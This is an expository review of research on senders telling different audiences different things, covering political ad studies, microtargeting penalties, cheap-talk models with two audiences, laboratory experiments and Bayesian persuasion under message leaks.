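Grose and colleagues write that the senators showed different faces "without being openly dishonest", which suggests that outright contradictions were rare or absent. Even if an experiment of this size found no contradictions, it couldn't distinguish well between a practice that is very rare and one that 3% of politicians engage in. If 3% contradicted themselves when tested in this way, a random group of 100 politicians would include none of them about 5% of the time.

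Researchers have examined far more campaign advertisements than letters, but to answer other questions. In *Campaigning Online*, Ballard, Hillygus and Konitzer (2016) studied 840 different display advertisements, the kind that appear beside the text on a website, from the 2012 presidential race. Of these, 737 came from Barack Obama's campaign and 103 from Mitt Romney's. About 37% tried to persuade people, 25% asked for money, 20% recruited supporters and 18% urged people to vote. The mix changed with the audience. Persuasion accounted for 44% of the advertisements on neutral or non-political websites but less than 23% on partisan ones, where the campaigns most often asked for donations.

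The Obama campaign also adapted its advertisements to particular groups. About 30% of them visibly appealed to one part of the electorate, compared with 10% of Romney's, and a fifth of those aimed at women appeared on sites such as oprah.com. This is tailoring, but most of it could hardly produce a contradiction. If a campaign asks its supporters for $5 and tells undecided voters about its tax policy, only the tax message contains a claim that could conflict with another.

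Content studies of this kind would miss most contradictions if there were any, because the coders look at advertisements one at a time. Ballard and colleagues' coding scheme had 50 fields for each advertisement, covering issues, tone and purpose, among other things. A contradiction exists only between two advertisements, and Obama's 737 advertisements make 271,216 possible pairs. A coder who wrongly saw a conflict in one pair in a thousand would report about 271 contradictions that didn't exist. On the much simpler question of an advertisement's main purpose, two coders agreed 93.6% of the time.

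The sample also missed advertisements that campaigns aimed at people because of their browsing, searches or Facebook likes, since it came from a search engine that crawled the web from a "neutral machine", one with no personal history. A campaign that wanted to tell two groups incompatible things would probably prefer those targeted advertisements to a banner that any visitor to a website can see. Ballard and colleagues cite earlier research which found that candidates raise divisive issues more often in narrowly targeted material, such as direct mail, than in broadcast advertising, where they prefer to talk about goals that nearly everyone shares.

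Facebook's archive gave researchers a larger collection of advertisements in Germany in 2021, but few details about who saw them. In *Political Advertisement and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media*, Righetti, Giglietto and colleagues analysed 13,707 advertisements paid for by bodies connected to the seven main parties. They looked for the most extreme targeting they could see, advertisements shown only to women or only to people under about 35, and checked whether the text or pictures clearly addressed that group. They did in 66% of the advertisements that only young people saw, but in only 25% of those that only women saw.

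Some of the remaining advertisements may not have been targeted at women or young people. Facebook's software helps decide who sees an advertisement, so an all-female audience doesn't prove that the party asked for one. Missing advertisements that were targeted is probably the more serious error. The archive gave age, gender and region, but advertisers could also choose people by education, interests, past purchases or a list of email addresses. The FDP had used such categories to reach frequent travellers and people interested in green issues, and messages like these would not have stood out in a search by age and gender. Righetti and colleagues call their findings on microtargeting inconclusive.

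López Ortega's *Are microtargeted campaign messages more negative and diverse?* (2022) compared microtargeted political advertisements with ordinary ones. He used software to sort 4,091 Facebook advertisements from elections in Germany and Austria in 2017 and in Italy and Sweden in 2018. He expected campaigns to attack their opponents more in microtargeted advertisements, because rivals and journalists would be less likely to notice. He found no significant difference in negativity, but the microtargeted advertisements seemed to cover a wider range of topics.

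Selective emphasis would explain the wider range of topics. The result on negativity is also mildly reassuring, since campaigns that used narrow targeting to avoid scrutiny might have started with attacks. But that result doesn't show whether campaigns contradicted themselves. Microtargeting was also extensive only in the Swedish election, the most recent of the four, so much of the data comes from campaigns that had barely begun to use it.

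None of these advertising studies measured how often campaigns contradict themselves. Given their figures, the practice could be almost nonexistent, or it could be fairly common in channels the researchers couldn't see. To measure it, researchers would need to randomly sample pairs of messages that the same sender sent to different audiences on the same question. People who didn't know who the sender was would then judge whether both messages could be true. Researchers would also need pairs sent to the same audience, to find out how often a campaign contradicts itself by accident.

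### When the wrong people get the message

A tailored message can lose votes if it reaches the wrong people, as Republican campaigners warned in 2024. Hersh and Schaffner (2013) tested this in *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*. Their survey showed four groups of potential voters messages from Williams, an invented candidate for Congress (Yale Alumni Magazine, *Barack and Mitt, take note*). Voters rarely preferred an appeal aimed at their own group to a general one. People outside the group thought less of Williams for making the targeted appeal, enough to cancel his gains within the group.

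Whether targeting pays therefore depends on how accurately a campaign can aim. Let g be the average gain in support from each person who gets the right message, l the average loss from each person who gets the wrong one, and q the share of recipients who get the wrong one. The average effect per recipient is

(1 − q) × g − q × l,

which falls to zero when q = g / (g + l). Suppose a campaign gains 4 votes for every 100 people it reaches correctly and loses 12 for every 100 it reaches by mistake. These numbers are invented, but with them the gains disappear once a quarter of the recipients are the wrong people.

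The survey may exaggerate the penalty. Williams had no history, so a single message was much of what participants knew about him, while real candidates have records and reputations that make any one leaflet matter less. The survey also ensured that participants saw the message. The experiment's strength is that Hersh and Schaffner decided who saw what, so the messages must have caused any systematic difference in the responses.

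*Targeted Issue Messages and Voting Behavior* (Endres, 2020) studied the same problem in a real election and found a much smaller penalty. Endres combined the official contact records of Romney's 2012 campaign with survey data and turnout records from two closely fought states. The campaign had used estimates of people's opinions to choose which issue to raise with each voter. The estimates were sometimes wrong, so some voters heard about an issue on which they agreed with Romney (a congruent message) and others heard about one on which they disagreed with him (an incongruent message).

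Democrats who received a congruent message were less likely to support Obama and more likely to vote for Romney or stay at home. Incongruent messages had little effect on Democrats, and neither kind of message had much effect on Republicans. In the formula, l, the loss from a targeting mistake, was close to zero, so a campaign could make many such mistakes with little harm.

Endres could observe whom the campaign contacted, but he couldn't assign the messages himself. The campaign chose people because its data suggested that they might agree with Romney on something, and these Democrats may have been more likely to desert Obama even without a message. So the apparent gain from congruent messages may be partly due to whom the campaign chose. Incongruent messages may have had little effect because Democrats who disagreed with Romney were probably going to vote for Obama anyway.

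The two results can therefore both be right. The penalty Hersh and Schaffner found should matter most for voters who might still support the candidate, such as independents who know little about either side, and least for firm partisans. They also tested appeals to groups, which can make everyone else feel left out, while Endres studied positions on issues. A farmer may be less annoyed by a gun rights message he disagrees with than by learning that the candidate has promised special benefits to city teachers.

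Better data would weaken whatever deterrent there is. As Malhotra pointed out to Chipman, the senators' offices knew only each constituent's view on immigration. A sender who knows far more can make q very small, and then the total penalty is small even if the penalty per mistake is large.

### The same vague message for everyone

Campaigns that can't target voters accurately can take the simpler option of giving everyone the same vague message. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) asked a nationally representative sample of American adults to choose between candidates who stated their positions more or less precisely. On average, vagueness did not put voters off and may have attracted them. When the candidates had no party labels, vagueness appealed especially to people who didn't mind risk or were unsure what policy they wanted.

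Observing real campaigns would not have shown whether vagueness hurts candidates. Politicians tend to be vague in front of audiences that won't punish them for it, so vagueness would look harmless even if other audiences hated it. People also tend to know more about the positions of candidates they already like. Tomz and Van Houweling avoided both problems by choosing how vague each candidate would be. However, participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, and no rival or reporter pressed the candidate to be specific.

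A vague message leaves nothing to compare, and it can't reach the wrong person because the sender wrote it for everybody. Hersh and Schaffner also found that voters rarely prefer targeted appeals to general ones. Together, these points suggest that many politicians have little to gain from telling two groups opposite things. A sender like the river company is more tempted to do so, because its audiences will act only on specific assurances that contradict each other.

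## Game theory and laboratory tests: addressing audiences separately or together

A company that has to give two towns conflicting assurances will want to speak to each town alone. If the towns insisted on a joint meeting, the company would have to give both the same answer, and might then have a reason to give a true one. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when this happens and when a joint meeting instead destroys trust that existed in private. Their model is about cheap talk, meaning claims that cost nothing to make, bind nobody and cannot be verified, such as a leaflet's claim about how many people a future plant will employ.

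### Two towns and two roads

In the model, a sender knows which of two states of the world is true, and two receivers don't. Each receiver chooses between two actions, and which one she prefers depends on the state. The sender's gain from one receiver's choice doesn't depend on what the other receiver does. The river company doesn't fit that last assumption, because it needed both towns to vote for the same plant. So suppose it already has permission to build, and each town is voting only on a new road on its own side of the river. In state 1 the plant will employ many people, and in state 2 it will employ hardly any. The east town wants its road only in state 1, and the west town only in state 2.

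The company wants both roads in either state. The east road leads to housing for workers, so it is worth 3 to the company in state 1 but 1 in state 2. The west road leads to a port, which matters more to an automated plant, so it is worth 3 in state 2 but 1 in state 1.

Farrell and Gibbons measure the sender's gain when a receiver makes the right choice for herself instead of the wrong one. Let v1 and v2 be the company's gain from the east town's right choice in states 1 and 2, and let w1 and w2 be the same for the west town. In state 1 the east town is right to approve its road, so v1 = 3. In state 2 it is right to refuse, which loses the company a road worth 1, so v2 = −1. By the same reasoning, w1 = −1 and w2 = 3.

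Now suppose the company meets the east town alone, and the town believes what it hears. In state 1 the truth earns the company 3 and a lie earns it 0, so it tells the truth. In state 2 the truth earns −1 and a lie earns 0, so it lies. It would therefore promise jobs in both states, and a town that understands this learns nothing from the promise. Honest talk with the east town in private requires

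v1 ≥ 0 and v2 ≥ 0,

and honest talk with the west town in private requires w1 ≥ 0 and w2 ≥ 0. The company fails both tests. Left to itself, it would always promise the east town jobs and the west town an automated plant.

At a joint meeting both towns hear one claim. If they believe it, the truth leads both to choose rightly and a lie leads both to choose wrongly, so the company adds up its gains from the two towns. Honest talk in public requires

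v1 + w1 ≥ 0 and v2 + w2 ≥ 0.

Both sums are 2. In state 1, a false claim that the plant is automated would win the west road, worth 1, but lose the east road, worth 3. In state 2, a false promise of jobs would lose the road to the port. The company therefore has a reason to tell the truth in public, although neither town could have trusted it in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their possible examples include a firm that wants its bond-raters to think profits are high and its union to think they are low, and a politician who wants the votes of both liberals and conservatives.

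### When an extra listener helps or harms

A sender who would be honest with each receiver in private would also be honest in public, because sums of non-negative numbers can't be negative. The reverse doesn't hold, which leaves five cases. The numbers below are illustrations.

| Case | v1, v2 | w1, w2 | Sums | Honest in private with | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | both receivers | yes |
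| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | 2, 2 | one receiver | yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | neither | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, 1 | −2, 2 | one receiver | no |
| No communication | 1, −3 | −3, 1 | −2, −2 | neither | no |

For one-sided discipline, imagine a car maker that has decided whether its next model will be small or large. Its suppliers need to prepare for the right size, which is worth 3 to the car maker either way. A rival would like to bring out a car of the same size, which would cost the car maker 1. Alone with the rival, the car maker would lie in both states, and the rival would take no notice. But a public announcement also reaches the suppliers, and misleading them would cost the car maker more than it gains by misleading the rival. The rival can therefore believe the announcement. (The car maker would rather have told its suppliers in private.)

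Farrell and Gibbons describe the opposite effect, subversion, using a firm that speaks to investors and to a rival that may enter its market. Suppose the firm gains 1 whenever investors judge the market correctly, loses 3 if the rival learns that the market is strong and enters, and gains 1 if the rival learns that it is weak and stays out. In private, the firm would tell investors the truth. In public, admitting that the market is strong would give the firm 1 − 3 = −2, while lying would give it 0, so it would call the market weak in both states. Investors would then have to ignore the firm even when the market was weak. Letters of recommendation may work similarly, since the writer may be less honest if the subject will read the letter.

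Mutual discipline requires more than a speaker who wants two audiences to believe opposite things. In the last row of the table, the company still wants both roads, but each road is worth 3 when its town would refuse it and only 1 when its town would approve it. Telling the truth would always lose the company the more valuable road, so even at joint meetings, the towns would have no reason to believe anything it said about jobs.

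### When the sender would rather say nothing

Even when honest public talk is possible, it may not happen. There is always another equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour) where the receivers ignore the sender, so the sender has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Gibbons argue that people will usually avoid this outcome if everyone would gain from honest talk, because the sender can point out that it has a reason to make its claim only if the claim is true.

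However, a sender may prefer to stay silent, depending on what the receivers do when they have heard nothing. In the mutual discipline case, if each town refuses its road unless it is fairly sure about the plant, the company gets neither road by staying silent, so it will want to speak. But if even odds are enough for each town to approve, a silent company gets both roads, which is worth 3 on the model's scale in either state, compared with 2 for telling the truth.

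Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay as long as she has a good enough chance, and the boss, who wants to keep both, does best by revealing nothing. They expect a sender in this position to avoid speaking in public but perhaps be willing to make meaningless statements in private. The vague candidate in Tomz and Van Houweling's experiment similarly lost little by leaving everyone to guess. A joint meeting helps the two towns only if they are prepared to refuse the roads when the company won't give a number.

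The original river company is in a worse position, because it needs both towns to approve one plant and any believable answer will lose it one of them. *Going Public* (Du, Li and Xu, 2026) studies group decisions of this kind. A principal learns something about a project and proposes it, and the project goes ahead if enough of the other members accept. She can achieve anything with a public message that she can achieve with private ones. Once she has decided to propose the project, she wants every vote, so she would privately tell each member whatever is most likely to persuade him. The members know this, so they learn nothing from private messages beyond the fact that she made the proposal.

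A public message can work better than private ones when two members are "conflicting allies", Du and colleagues' term for members who each share some interests with the principal but conflict with each other. She can then side publicly with one of them, chosen at random, and that member has some reason to trust her. This would not help a company that needs both towns. The result also depends on the principal being unable to commit in advance to a rule for what to reveal. Du and colleagues note that Chan and colleagues (2019) found private communication better for a sender who can make such a commitment, as in models of Bayesian persuasion.

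### Adding private details or proof

With only two states, a sender can reveal everything or nothing. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, let the truth be any number between 0 and 1, which makes partial honesty possible. An engineer, for example, might know how high a flood wall should be, on that scale, and advise two councils that each build a section. The engineer wants both sections to match the true number, but each council wants that number plus a bias of its own.

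If one council is biased by −1/2 and the other by +1/2, the engineer can't credibly tell either of them anything in private. In public, only the average bias matters. Here it is zero, so the engineer can tell both councils the whole truth. Goltsman and Pavlov write that speaking in public lets the sender "commit not to tell each receiver a different lie". If the biases are instead 0 and +1/2, the engineer can tell the unbiased council everything in private, but the average bias of 1/4 is too large for any honest public statement.

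Milder biases allow a public statement that is true but rough. With biases of 0 and 0.3, for example, Goltsman and Pavlov's model implies that the engineer can credibly announce only whether the number is above or below 0.8. The engineer could then give the unbiased council more detail in private. They show that combining public and private messages often conveys more than either alone, although the sender may do better by withholding some of the private detail. If the unbiased council were going to learn the exact number anyway, a false public statement near the 0.8 mark would hardly mislead it, so the engineer would have less reason to keep that statement honest.

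An honest sender may therefore have good reasons to tell one audience more than another. The engineer's messages would differ, but all of them would be true.

Koessler (2008), in *Lobbying with two audiences*, makes another change to the model by allowing certifiable statements, which a sender can back with proof. He finds that mutual discipline then disappears and that mutual subversion, which is impossible with cheap talk, becomes possible. In mutual subversion, each receiver would learn the whole truth in private but not in public.

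The two towns illustrate both results. Suppose the company can show a signed labour agreement if the plant will employ many people, and an order for robots if it won't. In a private meeting, the east town can ask to see the agreement and assume there are no jobs if the company refuses. In the mutual discipline case, a company that has the agreement will show it, and one without it gains nothing by staying silent. The west town can do the same with the order for robots. Both towns then learn the truth without a joint meeting, so mutual discipline adds nothing.

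A joint meeting can also make things worse. In the last row of the table, each town could get the truth in private by assuming the worst whenever the company offered no proof. At a joint meeting, both towns have to draw the same conclusion from the company's silence, and they can't both assume the worst because the worst news for one is the best news for the other. If each town would approve its road at even odds, at least one will approve whatever they conclude. By revealing the truth, the company would win a road worth 1 and lose one worth 3, so it has a reason to withhold its documents. Towns that can demand proof may do better to meet the company separately.

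### What students did in the laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested Farrell and Gibbons's predictions in an experiment with 48 Princeton students. In each round, a computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result only to the sender, who then sent the message "heads" or "tails" and was free to lie. The receiver saw the message and chose one of two actions.

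The students first played 18 rounds with one receiver, then 20 rounds with two receivers who got the same message. The computer formed new groups and assigned new roles every round. Students earned between about $25 and $33, including $10 for turning up. Each game with two receivers was the sum of two games that the students had already played with one, so the researchers could see what a second listener changed. In the mutual discipline game, for example, the sender lost 10 points on heads and gained 20 on tails when one receiver chose correctly, and these amounts were swapped for the other receiver. Telling the truth to both at once therefore gained the sender 10 points on either heads or tails.

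The table gives the share of messages that were true and the share that receivers believed, meaning they chose the action that would have been best if the message were true. In theory, both figures should be 100% where honest talk is possible and 50% where it isn't. A receiver is friendly if their right choice always helped the sender and opposed if it always hurt the sender.

| Game and receiver | True, one receiver | True, two receivers | Believed, one receiver | Believed, two receivers |
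|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual discipline, conflict on heads | 43% | 94% | 81% | 95% |
| Mutual discipline, conflict on tails | 63% | 94% | 85% | 92% |
| One-sided discipline, friendly | 96% | 92% | 97% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline, opposed | 72% | 92% | 56% | 17% |
| Subversion, friendly | 97% | 80% | 97% | 22% |
| Subversion, opposed | 72% | 80% | 56% | 69% |

The senders behaved much as Farrell and Gibbons had predicted. Mutual discipline had the clearest effect, raising truthful messages from about half to 94%. Battaglini and Makarov compared each of the five two-receiver games, including full communication and no communication, to the two one-receiver games that make it up. In all ten comparisons, the senders' honesty rose, fell or stayed about the same, as the theory predicted.

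The receivers' behavior matched the theory in eight of the ten comparisons. The most striking exception was the opposed receiver in one-sided discipline. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, because they also had a friendly receiver to inform, but opposed receivers acted on the message only 17% of the time. Assuming they were no more likely to believe true messages than false ones, they made the right choice in only about 22% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these students considered their own conflict with the sender but ignored the other receiver. Mutual discipline was easier for receivers, perhaps because most of them had already believed the sender in private.

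In subversion, senders were more honest and friendly receivers more suspicious than the theory predicts. Although 80% of the messages were true, friendly receivers mostly did the opposite of what the message implied, when in theory they should have ignored it.

Receivers improved with practice. Battaglini and Makarov ran a regression on the games in which a receiver's own relationship with the sender was a poor guide to the sender's honesty. For the receiver who struggled most, the estimated extra mistakes fell from about 59 percentage points in the first round with two receivers to about 23 in the twentieth. They conclude that such mistakes tend to disappear, but many remained when the experiment ended.

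Some students also consistently departed from the theory. Even in one-receiver games that rewarded lying, about one in ten told the truth at least 80% of the time, and about one in five believed the sender as often. In the published version of the study, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov (2014) describe these students as systematically truthful senders and trusting receivers.

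More honesty doesn't always lead to better decisions. In *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, Li and Peeters gave the sender the role of a firm with a reason to understate the size of its market to two possible competitors. The senders' messages were more truthful than standard theory predicts, and the receivers noticed this. Even so, the competitors' entry decisions and the payoffs were no better than they could have been without communication.

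### Why private lies can still work

A sender who meets both audiences together can't tell them different things, so a joint meeting prevents contradictions but doesn't help detect them. In the two-receiver rounds, the software sent the same message to both students, and in the one-receiver rounds, the sender had only one student to address. Senders therefore couldn't contradict themselves, and the experiment can't show how often people would if they could.

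Outside the laboratory, the sender usually chooses whether to address audiences separately or together. Nobody could have made Future Coalition PAC show the same advertisement in Michigan and Pennsylvania. Lincoln in effect defended himself at Galesburg by saying that he had never had a private forum. Farrell and Gibbons ask what a listener should conclude when someone tells her in private what he could have said in public, but leave the question open because their model is too simple to answer it.

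Farrell and Gibbons also deliberately leave reputation out of their model. The sender speaks only once, so it has no earlier statement to remember and no reputation to lose, and nobody punishes it if the receivers later find out that it lied. This omits most of what makes a contradiction dangerous to a real sender. If both towns believed whatever the company told them in private, the company would get both roads, worth 3 on the model's scale, compared with 2 for telling the truth in public. An expected penalty of more than 1 would make the truth more attractive, and the risk that a private message leaks is one source of such a penalty.

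In theory, the company wouldn't need this deterrent, because rational towns would ignore what it said in private. But in the one-receiver parts of the mutual discipline game, which are the closest match to the company's private meetings, the students believed 81% and 85% of messages, when only 43% and 63% were true. Battaglini and Makarov found no significant learning in the one-receiver rounds, although the students played each of those games only three times. Sheremeta and Shields (2012), in *Do Liars Believe?*, report a similar result from a game in which a receiver decides whether to invest. When the true state was unfavourable, 60% of senders were willing to call it favourable, yet 67% of receivers invested after a favourable message.

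How much belief would the company need? Suppose each town believes a private promise with probability b, and otherwise refuses its road. In either state, the company gets the road worth 3 with probability b, and loses 1 if the other town doesn't believe it, so lying to both in private brings an average of

3b − (1 − b) = 4b − 1.

If b is above 75%, this is more than the 2 the company would get by telling the truth in public. The students' rates of 81% and 85% are both higher than that. The towns wouldn't have to be unusually gullible for the company to do better this way, though voters who have lived beside it for years may be harder to fool than students playing for a few dollars.

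Private messages can even persuade fully rational people who know that they may be hearing a lie. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, imagines a politician who needs only a bare majority and can send each voter a private advertisement. Suppose there are 101 voters, who all want to elect her if she is competent and who start with a 40% belief that she is. If she is competent, she tells all of them so. If she isn't, she picks 51 at random, tells them that she is competent, and tells the other 50 the truth. A voter who hears the good news knows that it may be false, but also that he was more likely to hear it if it was true. By Bayes' rule, his belief rises to

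0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 51/101) ≈ 57%,

so he votes for her, and she wins whether or not she is competent.

This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that private messages give voters no information. The two models differ in how much the sender values extra votes. In Du and colleagues' model, every member has a small chance of voting at random, so one more supporter always helps and the principal would never discourage anyone. Salcedo's politician has no use for a 52nd vote, so she can be honest with 50 people, and her honesty with them makes the good news believable to the rest. If she wanted a landslide, she would lie to everyone and nobody would have a reason to listen.

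The candidate's strategy also produces many contradictions. If she is incompetent, and a voter who has heard the good news compares advertisements with another voter chosen at random, there is a 50% chance that she told the other voter the opposite. In Salcedo's model, however, voters never see each other's private messages.

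## Mathematical models of leaks between audiences

If the voters in Salcedo's model could compare advertisements, the incompetent candidate's plan could easily fail. A private message leaks when it reaches someone in another audience. Economists and computer scientists have calculated how much a sender who expects and plans for leaks loses to them. Depending on who shares with whom, the sender can lose almost everything or nothing, and sometimes does better when people share more.

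Most of these calculations use Bayesian persuasion, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and receivers who know the rule update their beliefs accordingly. Suppose a software company has one potential client, who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its new product is good and will buy only if that chance is at least one-half. The company commits to recommending the product whenever it is good, and half the time when it is bad. After a recommendation, the client's belief that the product is good is

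(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2,

so the client buys. The company makes a sale two-thirds of the time, even though only a third of its products are good and the client knows exactly how it decides what to say. With several clients and private messages, it can do better still, because it can choose which of them to mislead each time.

### Three buyers and one leak

Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2025), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a seller who sends private advertisements to three potential buyers. A buyer follows a recommendation only if the seller doesn't recommend bad products too often. In symbols, the condition is

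P(recommendation | bad) ≤ θ × P(recommendation | good),

where θ is higher for buyers who are easier to persuade. The software client had θ = 1/2. Here, an easy-going buyer has θ = 1, a cautious buyer has θ = 0.5 and a sceptic has θ = 0.001. The seller's profit is 0.5 from one sale, 1.29 from two and 2.13 from three.

If the product is good, the best private rule recommends it to all three buyers. If it is bad, the rule recommends it to the easy-going buyer alone 50% of the time, to the easy-going and cautious buyers 49.9% of the time, and to all three in the remaining 0.1%. This misleads each buyer as often as that buyer will tolerate. The average profit from a bad product is

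0.5 × 0.5 + 0.499 × 1.29 + 0.001 × 2.13 ≈ 0.9.

Now suppose the sceptic posts her message online. If the product is bad, the seller has almost always advised her not to buy it. The other two know the seller recommends a good product to everyone, so they realise this one is bad and ignore their own recommendations. The seller makes sales only in the 0.1% of cases where the sceptic also got a recommendation, and its average profit falls to about 0.002. Haghtalab and colleagues prove the best private rule has the same weakness with any number of buyers, unless all of them are equally easy to persuade.

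A single mismatch between messages does so much damage because it proves that the product is bad, since the seller never sends mixed messages about a good one.

### Hiding a bad product behind routine variation

The seller can protect itself by sending mixed messages about good products too. Under Haghtalab and colleagues' modified rule, when the product is good, the seller tosses a coin for each buyer and recommends it only to those whose coin lands heads. When the product is bad, the seller makes each set of recommendations a quarter as often as before, and otherwise recommends it to nobody.

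| Who gets a recommendation | Best private rule, good product | Best private rule, bad product | Modified rule, good product | Modified rule, bad product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-going buyer only | 0% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Easy-going and cautious buyers | 0% | 49.9% | 12.5% | 12.475% |
| All three | 100% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 0.025% |
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Any other combination | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

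Suppose the easy-going buyer gets a recommendation and then learns that the sceptic did not. Under the modified rule, this happens 25% of the time with a good product and 24.975% of the time with a bad one, so he learns almost nothing from the mismatch. For the cautious buyer, the corresponding probabilities are 25% and 12.475%. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.499, just within the 0.5 that she accepts. Both still buy, and the seller keeps a quarter of its original profit from a bad product, or about 0.22, which is roughly 100 times what it would have earned after the leak under the old rule.

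The seller has deliberately made innocent inconsistencies so common that a mismatch is no longer good evidence of a bad product. A political party that runs hundreds of versions of its advertisements, or an AI system whose answers vary at random, may get similar cover without planning it. But this only works if the honest messages vary in the same way as the dishonest ones. For example, often changing the pictures in its advertisements doesn't make it normal for a party to promise opposite policies to two groups.

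With this protection, the seller recommends a good product to only half of its buyers on average, so its profit from a good product falls from 2.13 to about 0.94 if nothing leaks. If it told everyone the truth, it would earn 2.13 from a good product and nothing from a bad one, and would have no reason to fear leaks. For these numbers, the modified rule earns more than telling the truth only if fewer than about 16% of the seller's products are good.

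The modified rule also protects the seller against only one leak per buyer. If the cautious buyer sees both other messages, and only the sceptic's advises against buying, that combination is almost as likely with a bad product as with a good one. She buys only if what she sees is at most half as likely with a bad product as with a good one, so she refuses.

### How the loss grows with more leaks

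Haghtalab and colleagues extend the analysis to n receivers, each of whom may see up to k leaked messages. The sender doesn't know which messages will leak. They define the price of robust persuasiveness as

PoRP(k) = (best payoff with no leaks) / (best payoff from a rule that survives any k leaks per receiver).

A price of 4 means that the sender keeps a quarter of what it could have earned in private. In the worst case, the price depends on how much the sender gains from each extra person it persuades:

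- If its gains accelerate, so that each extra person is worth more than the last, the price is of order min(2^k, n).
- If its gains diminish, so that each extra person is worth less, the price is of order k.

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. The river company is an extreme case of accelerating gains, because one town's approval of the plant is worthless without the other's.

The doubling comes from the coin tosses. A receiver who sees k leaked messages has k + 1 messages, counting her own, and each combination has probability 1/2^(k+1) when the product is good. The seller must make its recommendations of a bad product rarer by the same factor, or some combination would reveal that the product is bad.

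A sender with diminishing gains can manage with less protection. It recommends a good product to each receiver with a small probability γ instead of one-half. When the product is bad, it uses its old private rule with probability (1 − γ)^k, and then passes on each of the resulting recommendations with probability γ. Otherwise it recommends the product to nobody. Recommendations are now rare whether the product is good or bad, so a leaked recommendation gives little away, and the sender needs cover only for leaked advice not to buy. It keeps a share of at least

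γ × (1 − γ)^k

of its private payoff from a bad product. With k = 10 and γ = 0.1, that is about 3.5%, compared with about 0.05% for coin tosses. The method is much less useful to a sender with accelerating gains, because dropping even one person from a group can destroy most of the group's value.

With accelerating gains, the sender's loss from leaks stops growing at a factor of about n, the number of recipients, because by then a public announcement would work about as well. In the worst case, about ten leaks per person are enough to remove most of the advantage of sending private messages to 1,000 people, since 2^10 is 1,024.

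These losses are for the most damaging leaks possible. Haghtalab and colleagues also consider random leaks, where the sender cares only about its average payoff. For a sender with accelerating gains, the loss then depends heavily on how many people see the leaked messages. If one random person sees k other people's messages, the sender can limit its loss to a constant factor, however large k is, so an investigator who collects many messages but tells nobody does the sender little harm. If k random people post their messages for everyone to see, the loss can be of order k, at least under the simple rules Haghtalab and colleagues analyse, where the sender recommends the product to people in order from the easiest to persuade to the hardest.

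A sender can also prepare for random leaks by never telling certain people anything informative. If one of the three buyers, chosen at random, will post the message they received, the seller can always advise the sceptic not to buy. The seller then gives up selling good products to her, but its message to her reveals nothing. Haghtalab and colleagues estimate that the seller keeps about two-thirds of its 0.9.

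Leaks can be far more damaging when people's choices depend on one another. In another of their examples, receivers benefit from a good product only if everyone else adopts it too, as might happen with a messaging app. The sender can then lose almost its entire payoff from a single leak per person, whatever rule it uses.

### Nine clients and the links between them

A sender that knows who talks to whom can plan much more precisely. *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* (Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi, 2025) gives the example of a software company with nine potential clients. The company succeeds if at least five adopt its product, because others will then follow. As in the example with one client, each initially thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the product is good, and adopts it if their estimate rises to at least one-half. Clients who are linked see each other's messages.

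| Who shares messages | Links | Chance of success with a bad product | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 9/10 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four pairs, with one client alone | 4 | 5/6 | 8/9 (89%) |
| Neighbours on a circle | 9 | 9/10 | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everyone | 36 | 1/2 | 2/3 (67%) |

A good product always succeeds, so only the results for a bad one differ. The company can mislead each client about at most half of its bad products, or the client would stop trusting its recommendations. With nine clients, it can therefore mislead an average of at most 4.5 clients per bad product. The company does best if it misleads exactly five at a time, because misleading a sixth would gain it nothing.

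If nobody shares messages, the company can do exactly that. When the product is bad, the company recommends it to five randomly chosen clients 90% of the time and to nobody the other 10%. The average number of recommendations is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the overall chance of success is 1/3 + 2/3 × 9/10 = 14/15.

When eight of the nine clients are paired, both members of a pair see the same two messages and so make the same choice. The company can get exactly five adopters only by misleading two pairs and the unpaired client, whom it can mislead only half the time. Otherwise it has to mislead three pairs, which is one more client than it needs. Its best rule misleads five clients half the time, six a third of the time and nobody the remaining sixth. If all nine clients share their messages, the company has to mislead all of them or none, so it succeeds with only half of its bad products.

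Surprisingly, the company does as well when the clients form a circle as when nobody shares anything. The clients can form the circle by keeping the four pairs and adding five links. Each client then sees three messages, whereas before the paired clients saw two and the client without a partner saw one. One way for the company to achieve this result is to recommend the product to everyone when it is good. When it is bad, 90% of the time the company picks two neighbouring clients, advises them against the product and recommends it to the other seven. The two clients on either side of the chosen pair see the warning and realise that the product is bad, but the remaining five see only recommendations and adopt it.

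The company needed four clients to learn the truth so that it could mislead the other five and still keep its average down. It told two of the four and relied on leaks to inform the other two. The five who adopted the product each saw three matching recommendations, but these were no better evidence than one recommendation would have been without sharing, because the company planned for clients to compare them.

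The extra links make the clients worse off, because a bad product now succeeds 90% of the time instead of 83%, while a good one still succeeds every time.

### When more sharing helps the sender

The circle works because no client sees everything that another client sees. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* that this condition is crucial. If nobody in a network sees everything that somebody else sees, a sender who knows the network can do as well as if every message were completely private, whatever the sender and receivers want. The pairs don't meet this condition because each partner sees everything the other sees.

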